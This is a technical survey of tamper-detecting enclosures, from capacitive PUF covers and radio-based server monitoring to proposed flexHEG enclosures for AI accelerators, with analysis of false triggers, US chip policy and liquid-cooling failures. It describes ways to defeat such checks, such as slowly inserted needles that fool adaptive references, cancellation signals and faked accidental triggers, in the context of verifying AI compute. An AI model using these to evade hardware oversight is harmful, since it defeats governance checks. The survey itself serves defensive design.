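Drift is a change with a harmless cause, such as heat, and noise is random variation between readings taken moments apart. The device responds when a reading differs from the reference by more than a threshold. Normal use will trigger the device if the threshold is smaller than the drift and noise together, but the device may miss an attack if the threshold is larger than the attack's effect. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a "dilemma". Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the designs below are mainly intended to reduce the drift or to use a measurement that an attack changes much more than the weather does.

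### Covers that produce the key

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes a 14 cm square cover made from flexible circuit board. The cover has 16 electrodes on each of two layers, and each of the 256 pairings between the layers has a small capacitance, the ability to store charge across a gap. Manufacturing leaves the electrodes slightly uneven, so every cover has its own unpredictable set of capacitances. Engineers call a random physical fingerprint like this a physical unclonable function (PUF).

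The device calculates a key from the capacitances each time it starts, then uses that key to decrypt its other secrets. If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the capacitances change and the calculation gives the wrong key. The key does not exist between uses, so the cover needs no battery that could run down and trigger an erasure. An unpowered cover is also easier to ship because it cannot raise a false alarm in transit. Immler and colleagues point out that battery-backed monitors are already armed when they leave the factory, and are more likely to give false alarms in transit because heat and vibration there often exceed the levels in service.

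However, the key must be identical every time, even though the measured capacitances never are. To remove most of the drift, the circuit first drives two neighboring electrodes with opposite signals, so that it measures only the difference between their capacitances. The capacitances are around 50 picofarads, while the differences are at most 132 femtofarads, nearly 400 times smaller. This leaves 128 values in eight groups. Temperature mainly shifts all the values in a group together, so software then subtracts each group's average from its values.

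The software then rounds each value by dividing the range into intervals and using only the interval's label for the key. At the factory, the device stores each value's distance from the center of its interval. It subtracts that distance at every later start, which leaves equal room for drift on both sides. Immler and colleagues chose the width of the intervals with the formula

*width* = 2 × 3.29 × *σ* + 2 × *d*,

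where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *d* is the largest drift left after the subtractions. The factor 3.29 means that noise alone puts a value in the wrong interval about once in 1,000 readings. The noise was 39 units when the circuit took ten readings per value (a unit is about 0.013 femtofarads). To find *d*, they put the circuit and three covers, one after another, through a cycle between −20 °C and 60 °C. The remaining drift was less than 130 units. The formula gives about 517 units, and they used roughly 500.

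About half of that width is there only to tolerate temperature changes. This extra width reduces the information in each value from 5.2 bits to 4.2, which still leaves over 500 bits in the whole cover. Immler and colleagues calculated that even 400 units of drift would leave more than 3 bits per value, which is plenty for a key. But the intervals would then be about 1,057 units wide, so a value could move 500 units from the center without changing the key. They count a shift of 500 units as drilling damage, so the cover would become less sensitive to attacks well before it had too little information for a key.

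An error-correcting code would correct the few values that still end up in the wrong interval. Temperature typically caused fewer than three to five such errors. A 0.3 mm hole shifted at least 23 values by 500 units or more, so a code that corrects a handful of errors can easily distinguish a cold cover from a drilled one. The gap narrowed when the researchers repaired the cut electrodes with fine copper wire. A repaired 5 mm hole left 18 wrong values, and a repaired 0.3 mm hole left only eight. An attacker could also work at the temperature at which the factory first derived the key, so that temperature drift uses up none of the code's capacity to correct errors.

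The repaired holes still showed up in a second measurement, of the full capacitances instead of the differences. The device responds if any capacitance is more than about 15% away from the current average. Warming the cover moves nearly all the capacitances in the same direction, so this comparison is not very sensitive to temperature.

Ageing had little effect on most of the cover. The researchers repeatedly dried covers at 110 °C and exposed them to 90 °C at 85% humidity, and most values returned to within 30 units of the original. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, where the expanding material strained tracks that resin would hold in place in a finished product. But the researchers did not age the measuring circuit, and they tested only three covers for temperature effects, compared with 115 for manufacturing variation. The evidence that a device would keep deriving its key for ten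 years is therefore weak.

The cover can also give a false alarm while the device is running. One limit applies to how far each value may move from its reading at the latest start, and another to how much it may change between consecutive readings. If the device starts in a freezing room and then warms up, harmless drift uses up part of the first limit. Restarting the device would set a new reference. Both limits have to suit the place where the device will work.

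The harm from an accidental trigger depends on how the device responds. If a very cold cover produces the wrong key, the accident is a soft tamper, because the cover's physical structure is still intact and the right key may return when it warms up. But Immler and colleagues also suggest blowing fuses to destroy the device once it detects an attack, and then the same cold would cause a hard tamper. A designer could allow several failed starts before doing anything irreversible, but that would also give an attacker several tries.

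Later work on this approach includes *FORTRESS*, another envelope that needs no battery, and *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025), a theoretical study.

### Radio waves inside a computer case

Capacitive covers are hard to extend to a whole computer. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) instead put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how much of a radio signal sent by one reached the other. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so an inserted needle changes the received signal at some frequencies.

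Their main instrument measured 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. At each one, they compared the current signal strength *H* with the reference *H*₀:

*d* = 1 − 2*HH*₀ / (*H*² + *H*₀²).

The result is 0 if the signal has not changed, 0.2 if it has doubled, and close to 1 if it has changed greatly. The device averages *d* over the frequencies and responds if the average exceeds the threshold.

In an empty metal box, the method detected a needle 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. Detection was harder in a working server, where the reading jumped when the power supply's fans started and again when the main fans did, and rose and fell with the processor's workload. Staat and colleagues dealt with this by first taking 300 readings under varying workloads and discarding the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. This step requires no knowledge of what an attack looks like, so a factory would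 not have to insert needles into every server to calibrate it.

They then ran the server for ten days, switching the processor between idle and full load in a cycle of about three hours. Its temperature varied by more than 20 °C. A robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep at 117 places. With the threshold just high enough to avoid all false alarms, the laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of them. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108. These counts leave out nearly a third of the places where a needle could enter the server, because the two antennas covered them poorly.

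The researchers chose the threshold to fit the readings from the test, so the absence of false alarms shows how much sensitivity remains once a designer has excluded them. It doesn't predict how many would occur in the following year. The instrument took a quarter of a second per measurement and the system averaged ten measurements per check, so a device working at that speed would make about 12.6 million checks a year. Even one false alarm per million checks would cause about a dozen erasures a year. Ten days of continuous checking would probably not reveal a rate that low.

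The readings drifted only slightly over the ten days, but a server may be in use for years. Staat and colleagues suggest gradually updating the reference to follow slow changes, but say this could enable new attacks. For example, someone might push in a needle by a fraction of a millimeter a day, so that the reference adjusts to it. Square's self-adjusting card reader has the same weakness.

The tests did not cover shipping, where a server could meet much greater heat and cold, humidity, vibration and shocks. The radio system also needs a backup battery and has to treat even a brief loss of power as possible tampering, so power loss can cause a false alarm, a problem that capacitive covers avoid. Unlike a sealed mesh, the radio system lets staff open the case for a repair and record a new reference afterward.

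### Setting the threshold with a fan running

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) measured how much detection a designer gives up to make the system tolerate a fan. A robot inserted a needle 0.3 mm thick into a desktop computer, to a depth of 20 mm, at 250 positions. Their radio signal was only 20 MHz wide, because one 7 GHz wide can interfere with other radio services and break spectrum rules. They also added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings, to change how the waves bounce around the case.

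They first set the threshold at the largest difference measured with the fan off. With the fan on, most readings exceeded this threshold even without a needle. They then raised it to the largest difference measured with the fan on. The table shows their percentages as counts out of 250 readings without a needle and 250 with one, all taken with the fan running.

| Panel setting | Threshold | False alarms in 250 readings | Needles detected out of 250 |
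|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tight (set with fan off) | 208 | 233 |
| Random | Loose (set with fan on) | 0 | 58 |
| Tuned to the fan | Tight (set with fan off) | 6 | 200 |
| Tuned to the fan | Loose (set with fan on) | 0 | 193 |

With a random panel setting, the tight threshold detects 175 more needles but adds 208 false alarms. Many of the extra detections are probably coincidental, because an alarm that sounds most of the time will also sound during most attacks. The same threshold detected only about 190 needles with the fan off, so the fan must have pushed many of the readings over the limit.

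To tune the panel, software tried different settings while the fan was running and kept one that made the readings vary least. After tuning, the tight threshold detects only seven more needles than the loose one, and it raises six false alarms in 250 checks. At that rate, a device that checked once a minute would have its first false alarm after about 42 minutes on average. The loose threshold is therefore the better choice for a circuit that erases keys. Tuning improves detection much more than moving the threshold does because it reduces the drift.

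These results change two conclusions from the 2021 work. The original design relied on a very wide signal, so that it could discard unreliable frequencies and still have enough left. The newer one gets useful detection from a narrow signal, although it still misses 23% of the needles. (They were thinner and shallower than those in the server test, so the detection rates are not directly comparable.)

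Staat and colleagues also thought it practically impossible for an attacker to calculate how an intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues argue that a determined attacker could build a copy of the computer, measure the needle's effect there and transmit a signal that cancels it. In their tests, secret random panel settings made the cancellation much less effective. But random settings don't reduce the fan's effect on the signal, and the researchers have not yet combined the two uses of the panel. They suggest doing so by finding many tuned settings and choosing among them at random.

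The 2025 experiment used one computer and one fan. It did not test whether a setting still works after the fan's bearing wears or someone installs a different fan model. The researchers leave long-term changes in temperature and humidity to further work, so the ten-day server test remains the better evidence about drift.

### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, propose spinning a coarse mesh around a stationary computer. An attacker would have to stop the mesh or build a robot that works on it while rotating at the same speed. An accelerometer on the mesh detects any slowing by measuring

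*a* = *ω*²*r*,

where *a* is the acceleration toward the axis, *ω* is the speed of rotation in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 cm from the axis, the acceleration is about 110 g, or 110 times gravity. At half that speed it is only a quarter as large, about 28 g.

If the alarm trips when the mesh slows to 500 revolutions per minute, an outside disturbance would have to change the reading by more than 80 g to cause a false alarm. Götte and Scheuermann compare this with the ground acceleration in earthquakes, which they put at about 0.3 g. Even Japan's 2011 Tohoku earthquake peaked at only about 3 g. Accelerations above 10 g in the structure of a car correspond to a crash at 30 km/h or more. Götte and Scheuermann conclude that any disturbance strong enough to resemble braking of the mesh would probably destroy the machine.

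That is convincing for earthquakes and passing trains, but a sharp knock can briefly exceed 100 g. The one-meter fall in the earlier payment terminal example reached 1,000 g for less than a millisecond. Nobody can stop and restart a heavy rotor that quickly, so a circuit can filter out the spike by averaging its readings over a longer time. Götte and Scheuermann also recommend mounts that damp shocks.

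A tighter limit would lose much of this margin. The acceleration depends on the square of the speed, so a 1% slowdown, which a worker bumping into the machine might cause, reduces the reading by about 2%, or roughly 2 g. A tighter limit would also add little protection against a person trying to rotate along with the mesh, though it might help more against a robot. People can tolerate about 20 g for a few seconds, and the acceleration 10 cm from the axis exceeds this even at 500 revolutions per minute.

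The prototype used an automotive accelerometer 5.5 cm from the axis. After correction for the sensor's fixed errors, its readings above 300 revolutions per minute were within 0.5% of the theoretical value. At 95 revolutions per minute the error was 8%, because a small remaining offset matters more when the acceleration is low. The device can correct for sensor drift without stopping by occasionally changing its speed slightly.

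Götte and Scheuermann base their case against accidental triggers on the sizes of the accelerations and the sensor's accuracy. They did not shake the prototype from outside or run it for months to count false alarms. The prototype also vibrated by itself, and they had to clamp it to a workbench to exceed 1,000 revolutions per minute.

A spinning mesh should make overheating less likely because it can have gaps that let air through. By one estimate, a processor sealed in 5 mm of resin could shed only about 30 watts of heat, while an ordinary heatsink with a fan could in theory handle 600.

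In exchange, the design depends much more on power. They estimate that the motor needs up to 10 watts, around 300,000 times as much as a 3-volt tamper circuit that draws 10 microamperes. A large laptop battery would keep the mesh spinning for ten hours, so an owner could not leave a spare on a shelf for years. Five such batteries would last 50 hours, enough for a 48-hour courier delivery. If the parcel arrived half a day late, the mesh would have stopped and the device would have erased its secrets.

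## Tamper response proposed for AI accelerators

An HSM's tamper response protects the owner's secrets from outsiders, but on an AI accelerator the suspected attacker may be the owner, because the aim is to assure other people that the owner is using the chip as promised. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to check each other's compliance, but inspectors who looked closely enough at a rival's training runs would also learn how its models work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device next to each chip that does the checking and reports only the result, such as whether a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation.

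These flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) have two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable computer that monitors the accelerator's work, checks it against a set of rules and signs the result with a secret key. The secure enclosure protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering, to prevent anyone from feeding the processor false data or copying its key. Some versions would only verify what the accelerator has done, while others would also block work that breaks the rules.

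Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of counting the operations used to produce a model. Each guarantee processor counts its own accelerator's operations and attaches its log to any data it sends to another accelerator. The receiving processor merges the logs and keeps the higher count for each source, so that no operation is counted twice. The finished model comes with a signed record of the total. If a tamper response erased one processor's key halfway through, the others would still have its count up to its last message, but nobody could trust any further work from that accelerator.

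Developers could write parts of this system as software or firmware, retrofit it to existing servers (for example, in the network card) or build it into new chips. Building it into chips offers the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Software and firmware could be ready sooner, but they rely on the hardware's existing physical protection.

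### Evidence for past use, response for future use

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough if the goal is to verify how someone has used an accelerator. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to trust that accelerator's records, and an owner who wanted to cheat on a large scale would have to open many enclosures without leaving a trace. Tamper evidence is not enough to guarantee how an accelerator will be used in the future, because an owner who no longer minds getting caught could break the seals and keep using it. For that guarantee, they argue, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules or extract the key.

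In the basic design by Petrie and colleagues, tampering wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs claims. An accidental trigger would resemble the loss of an IBM 4769's device key, although the accelerator might still be able to calculate. The response could optionally also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip so that it never works again. Petrie and Aarne also consider damaging the chip with a voltage surge or burning it with a reactive material.

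Like the capacitive covers, a PUF enclosure produces its own key, and it could make accidental triggering less harmful. Damage to the enclosure would leave the accelerator unable to decrypt the firmware it needs to run, but a key lost only to cold might return once the enclosure warms up. However, an attacker with one unencrypted copy of the firmware could get every disabled accelerator running again, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

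An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), was stricter, requiring that any way around the checks leave the device permanently inoperable. Since the protection also has to work while the accelerator is unplugged, the memo lists batteries, a power supply during shipping, and a fail-safe that destroys the chip if the power runs out. With this fail-safe, a flat battery would destroy the accelerator instead of just erasing a key, and a long enough delay in transit could ruin a whole shipment. Petrie and Aarne's later report mentions a battery but not this fail-safe.

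*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes eight trials of a prototype for the destructive part of a tamper response. Some arrangements pulverized the chip and others left it intact. The trials did not include a tamper sensor, so they provide no evidence about false triggers. The description states that the trigger tolerates stray electrical currents well but reports no test of this. It leaves safe containment and approval for transport to future work.

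### Chip, board, tray or rack

Petrie and Aarne leave open how much hardware one enclosure should contain, from a single chip to an entire data center. The table shows four of the choices for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. Each tray has two boards with two GPUs each. The entries are based on this layout and on the assumption that a trigger disables everything inside the enclosure.

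| Boundary | What crosses it | Repair that would open it | Accelerators lost to one trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Power, data, and heat through the package surface | None, since a faulty package needs replacing anyway | 1 |
| Board | Power, data, and either heat or coolant, depending on whether the cold plate is inside | Replacing a power component, or a cold plate inside the boundary | 2 |
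| Server tray | Coolant hoses, power, network cables and links to other GPUs | Replacing a board, network card, drive or leaking hose | 4 |
| Rack | Main coolant pipes, power feed and network cables | Replacing any tray, power supply or internal cable | 72 |

Cooling makes the small enclosures difficult to build. A cold plate is a metal block with liquid flowing through it that carries heat away from a chip. If the boundary runs between the chip and its cold plate, technicians can repair the plumbing without opening the enclosure, but all the heat must pass through the protective layer. According to Petrie and Aarne, one Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. At that power, a layer that adds only 0.01 °C per watt makes the chip 12 °C hotter.

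The boundary can instead go around the cold plate, with hoses passing through the enclosure, but an attacker might get in through the hose openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering each opening with a protective layer that lets liquid through, or sealing a closed loop of coolant inside and passing its heat to a second loop at the boundary. The closed loop avoids the openings but probably needs a pump inside, and nobody could repair the pump or a leak without breaking the seal.

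Large enclosures are probably quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. However, Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open a sealed enclosure, and opening one is harder to avoid when it contains more parts that can fail. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of needing repair in a given year, the chance that at least one needs repair is about 19% for a tray of four and 97.5% for a rack of 72.

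One proposal is to include spare accelerators so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. At the same 5% rate, eight spares would last a little over two years on average. Spares would not help after an accidental trigger, because the tamper response would disable them along with the other accelerators.

Enclosure size may affect the average number of accelerators lost less than the last column of the table implies. Suppose a data center has 72,000 accelerators, and each enclosure has a 0.1% chance of an accidental trigger per year. With an enclosure around each chip, the data center loses about 72 accelerators a year, typically one at a time. With 1,000 rack-sized enclosures, it loses about one rack a year, which is also 72 accelerators.

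But a rack-sized enclosure probably has a higher chance of a false trigger, since it has more sensors and more openings. If the chance were 1% a year, the data center would lose ten racks annually. With small enclosures, one cooling failure can heat many at once, which could trigger the tamper response on all 72 chips in a rack within minutes.

### False triggers, maintenance and recovery

Petrie and Aarne say little about accidental triggers. Their design goals include rare false positives, cooling that works about as well as before and hardware that remains about as reliable. They give neither a target nor an estimate for the false positive rate.

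Their cost figures allow a rough estimate of how rare false triggers would have to be. They guess that added cost becomes a significant burden at about 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulations require the system. If every false trigger destroyed an accelerator, losing one in 100 over the hardware's life would use up a 1% budget, leaving nothing for the enclosure. Over a four-year life, that is about 0.25% a year.

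Some of their security measures would make this rate harder to achieve. The sensors they list include ones for temperature and its rate of change, and a cooling failure can affect both. They also suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that disabling one part does not defeat the system. Every extra sensor raises the chance of a false alarm, as with the pressed contacts in a large enclosure.

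The guarantee processor could also cause lockouts. For treaties between rival blocs, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests pairing two processors from different makers and locking the device if their outputs disagree. An ordinary fault in either processor could then stop the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's technical report also describes using three processors that decide by vote, which could tolerate a fault in one of them.

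Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. This should prevent a faulty software update from destroying a data center's accelerators, although a shared physical cause could still destroy them.

Petrie and Aarne say that more investigation is needed into how often AI accelerators are repaired and how far operators could reduce that frequency. They want the first enclosure project to study current maintenance practice and perhaps develop controlled access procedures, so that nobody can disguise tampering as a repair.

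The discussion of enclosures includes no procedure for returning an accelerator to service after a false trigger. Entrust's procedure for HSMs would be hard to apply to accelerators because it relies on the owner to investigate. An accelerator's owner might have faked an accidental cause, so other parties to an agreement would want their own inspectors to examine the device. Someone they trusted would also have to issue a new key. If the response had destroyed the chip, it could not be returned to service even if the trigger was shown to be accidental.

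Accelerator owners would also have less incentive than banks to choose a sensitive threshold. A bank that sets one on its HSM deals with the false alarms but also benefits from the protection. With an accelerator, the false alarms would fall on the owner, while much of the benefit would go to rival states or the public. The owner would therefore want a more tolerant threshold than the inspectors would.

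### Protection in current hardware and US policy

Many servers have an intrusion switch under the lid, but it typically just logs the opening or alerts an administrator. This helps against an outside intruder but is much less useful if the owner is the suspect, because the owner usually controls the logs. Data centers tend to have security cameras already, which Petrie and Aarne think would be fairly simple to adapt for tamper evidence.

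Nvidia's Confidential Computing feature isolates data on the GPU from the rest of the server and uses keys in the hardware to prove how the machine is configured. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim as of April 2025 that the feature was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that such features need further research and development before governments could rely on them to govern AI accelerators.

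Commercial hardware with full tamper response exists on a smaller scale. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with Level 4 certification in 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Adapting this protection to accelerators would be a big step because a B200 can produce about 50 times as much heat as an IBM 4769. Petrie and colleagues note that no standard for tamper protection suits AI chips, so buyers have no equivalent of the temperature and voltage rules for HSMs.

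US lawmakers have concentrated on smuggling. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed requiring exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal whether someone has illegally diverted them. On-site audits, attestations by a trusted company or location signals would all qualify, so the amendment does not require tamper response. It also states that it does not direct the government to require a kill switch or anything else that may hinder a chip's function, but this wording does not clearly forbid a kill switch. The amendment also requires a later study of ways to prevent tampering, after which the Commerce Department could require some of them.

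The amendment allows a rule requiring companies to report evidence of tampering, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Under such a rule, a false alarm might lead to an investigation, but the chip would keep working. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 made the reporting rule mandatory, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). In mid-November, Congress was still considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

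The US semiconductor industry's trade group called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". However, a congressman said Nvidia had told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That dispute is about location tracking and has little bearing on whether a tamper-responding enclosure would be practical.

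The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, an earlier US rule, may have come closer to requiring tamper response. Petrie and colleagues cite it when they suggest tamper response as a precaution against a foreign government seizing chips. But the Commerce Department later said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

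### Inspection and the problem of delay

Inspection and tamper evidence would avoid most of the harm from accidental triggers. If a seal tears or a camera fails, an inspector visits and the accelerator keeps running. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, which removes two causes of accidents. Petrie and colleagues accept that inspections and other simple methods might make flexHEG unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough. They also expect early versions of flexHEG to need occasional inspections.

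Petrie and Aarne's plan begins with tamper evidence. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data center accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. They suggest a separate project to develop tamper-responding enclosures that could withstand attacks by a state. They think such an enclosure may need a completely new design, because existing commercial protection may not be good enough for international agreements.

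The main objection to relying on evidence is that it may arrive too late. The 2024 memo argues that penalties after the fact may be useless if the violation leads to an AI catastrophe. The acceptable delay depends partly on how fast an owner could misuse the hardware. If an agreement limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, an owner with 100,000 accelerators, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach the limit in about 29 days. An inspector who came every three months could find the broken seals two months after the run had finished.

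More frequent reports would shorten the delay. Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting confidential data by having each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal and having someone investigate if the signal stops. A power cut or network fault would also stop the signal, but the false alarm would require only a visit. This could work well against an owner who wants to cheat secretly. It would not stop a government that openly expelled the inspectors and kept its accelerators running. In that case, other states would have about a month to respond before the run in this example passed the limit.

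## Cooling failures and coolant leaks in liquid-cooled AI racks

A tamper-responding enclosure around an AI accelerator would be much closer to heat and pressurized liquid than an HSM normally is. A rack of accelerators can give off more than 100 kilowatts, and if the pumps stop, the rack can reach an HSM's trip point in under a minute. No operator appears to have installed such enclosures in liquid-cooled racks, so predictions about them are inferred from how the racks and HSMs behave separately.

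### The coolant's path through a rack

Coolant circulates between the chips and a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains the pumps and a heat exchanger. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the CDU pumps coolant through supply and return branches for each rack. Sensors on the branches measure temperature and flow, and valves regulate the flow. A flexible hose leads to the rack manifold, a pipe that distributes the coolant within the rack. According to Nvidia's *Hardware*, coolant in the GB200 rack runs through the manifolds and then through cold plates on the processors.

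The trays plug into the manifold through quick connectors, whose internal valves close when the two halves separate. The server maker QCT (2025) says the GB200 uses "blind-mate" connectors, which join as a technician slides the tray into the rack. Companies share data center designs through the Open Compute Project, whose *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper* focuses on loops at positive pressure, where a leak pushes coolant out instead of drawing air in.

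According to QCT, a GB200 rack puts about 115 kW of heat into the liquid and 17 kW into the air. Its coolant can enter at up to 45 °C, leave at up to 65 °C and flow at up to 130 liters a minute. Lenovo gives 118 kW and 18 kW for the GB300 version. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for Nvidia's later Vera Rubin rack at 227 kW. The Rubin generation has no fans. According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, its coolant is three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol, enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C.

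The amount by which the coolant warms up on its way through the rack is

Δ*T* = *P* / (*f* × *c*),

where *P* is the heat in watts, *f* is the flow in kilograms per second and *c* is the liquid's heat capacity, about 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree for water. At 115 kW and 130 liters a minute, the rise is about 13 °C, so coolant that enters at 45 °C leaves at 58 °C. If a failed pump or a clogged filter halves the flow, the rise doubles and the coolant leaves at about 70 °C, above the 65 °C limit. A rack can therefore overheat while coolant is still flowing.

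A warm room can have a similar effect. QCT's stand-alone cooling unit, which passes the rack's heat to the surrounding air, removes 75 kW while keeping the coolant 10 °C above room temperature. If the heat it removes is proportional to that difference, removing 115 kW would take a difference of about 15 °C. The room would then have to stay below about 30 °C to keep the coolant at or below 45 °C, although QCT rates the system for rooms up to 35 °C.

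These problems can be hard to detect from the chips' temperatures. As a filter clogs, the pumps can keep the chips cool by working harder until they have no spare capacity left. *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* (Mainali, 2026) therefore recommends monitoring the coolant itself. An enclosure that measured only temperature might give no warning before it reached its temperature limit.

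### From a stopped pump to a shutdown

If the flow stops completely, the equipment initially heats up at a rate equal to its power divided by its heat capacity:

d*T* / d*t* = *P* / *C*,

where *C* is the energy in joules needed to warm everything by one degree. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses 12,000 joules per degree for a server with eight GPUs, including its cold plates, other metal and water. That is 1,500 per GPU. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works through the same calculation for a 5 kW module that weighs 25 kg. It heats up by 0.4 °C a second, and a margin of 25 °C lasts about a minute.

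The table shows how long equipment takes to warm from 45 °C, the highest permitted coolant temperature at the inlet, to 83 °C, the nominal soft limit of an IBM 4769. The assumed values are 1,200 watts per GPU for the server and 1,500 joules per degree per GPU for both racks.

| Equipment | Heat | Heat capacity (joules per °C) | Rate of rise | Time from 45 °C to 83 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital module | 5 kW | 12,500 | 0.4 °C a second | 95 seconds |
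| Server with eight GPUs | 9.6 kW | 12,000 | 0.8 °C a second | 48 seconds |
| GB200 rack | 115 kW | 108,000 | 1.1 °C a second | 36 seconds |
| Vera Rubin rack | 227 kW | 108,000 | 2.1 °C a second | 18 seconds |

The times for the racks are rough estimates, because their processors and network switches add metal that the eight-GPU server may not have. Nvidia's 45 °C coolant saves energy but leaves less time to respond to a failure. The paper on cooling allocation gives 27 °C as a typical supply temperature, and starting there would give the eight-GPU server another 22 seconds.

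These calculations assume the whole server heats evenly, but the chips heat up first. Suppose a chip's heat initially goes only into a 400-gram copper cold plate and the 50 grams of coolant inside it. Together they have a heat capacity of about 350 joules per degree, so a 1,200-watt chip warms them by about 3.4 °C a second. A chip with 10 °C to spare would reach its limit in about three seconds.

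Equipment makers give similarly short times. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) reports that temperatures become critical within seconds. According to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. That is plausible for a chip already close to its limit, but Vertiv sells cooling and backup power equipment, so it has a reason to emphasize the worst case.

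A hot chip first throttles, slowing down to produce less heat. At half power, its temperature rises half as fast, but without coolant flow it keeps rising until the chip shuts down. The paper on orbital data centers argues that the hardware must cut the power within a few seconds at most, because moving the work to another machine takes too long. An administrator responding to a temperature warning has even less chance of preventing a trip.

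### Heat after the power is off

The heat already in a chip spreads to its surroundings after a shutdown. Suppose the chip, the cold plate and the coolant inside are at 95 °C when the power goes off, and the rest of that GPU's share of the server is at 55 °C. With the heat capacities above, the temperatures even out at about 64 °C. A sensor on the circuit board would warm by about another 9 °C after the shutdown, but would stay well below 83 °C.

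If the shutdown came 30 seconds later, the extra time at 1,200 watts would add 24 °C, for a final temperature of about 88 °C. Some IBM cards within tolerance erase their secrets at that temperature. An enclosure with the same limits could erase its secrets even after the accelerator had turned off, because the tamper circuit would still be running on its battery.

Vertiv warns that memory, power regulators and storage may lack the main chip's thermal protection. If only the main chip shuts down, these parts might keep heating the enclosure. Passive cooling is also slow. By the figures in the paper on cooling allocation, a server without flow or power takes about 11 minutes to lose half of its temperature difference from the room. A sealed enclosure would probably take longer, so delaying the tamper response by a minute would do little to avoid a trip from lingering heat.

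Restoring coolant flow, for example by repairing a pump, could cause a different kind of trip. In the same paper's model, the heat removed is proportional to the flow and to the temperature difference between the server and the incoming coolant. If a server at 83 °C suddenly receives 27 °C coolant at 14 liters a minute, roughly eight GPUs' share of a GB200 rack's flow, it initially cools by almost 5 °C a second. This could set off a sensor that detects sudden chilling as a sign of attack, like the one in Ahmadi's patent, and erase a key that had survived the overheating.

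### Sensor position

The temperature of a working chip depends on the coolant and on how easily heat can reach it:

*chip temperature* = *coolant temperature* + *power* × *thermal resistance*.

In its article on warm coolant, Nvidia gives no chip temperature and states only that the cold plates keep devices within validated limits. If the thermal resistance between chip and coolant is 0.03 °C per watt, a 1,200-watt chip is 36 °C hotter than its coolant, or 81 °C with coolant at 45 °C. Some IBM 4769 cards reset at 81 °C, and a Thales Luna halts at 80 °C. An HSM's temperature sensor could therefore trigger a soft tamper during normal operation if it were mounted on such a chip.

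The table compares possible positions for a sensor with an 83 °C limit. The chip temperature is the estimate above, and the board temperature is also assumed.

| Position | Normal reading | Margin | What the sensor registers if the flow stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip | 81 °C | 2 °C | A rise within about a second |
| Board near the cold plate | 55 °C | 28 °C | A slower rise that continues after the shutdown |
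| Coolant outlet | 58 °C | 25 °C | Possibly little change, because the hot liquid no longer reaches the sensor |
| Coolant inlet | 45 °C | 38 °C | Possibly no change |

Moving the sensor from the chip to the inlet increases the margin by 36 °C, while using the IBM card's hard limit instead of its soft limit adds only 7 °C. A specification such as "erases its keys at 90 °C" is therefore of little use to a buyer who does not know where the sensor is.

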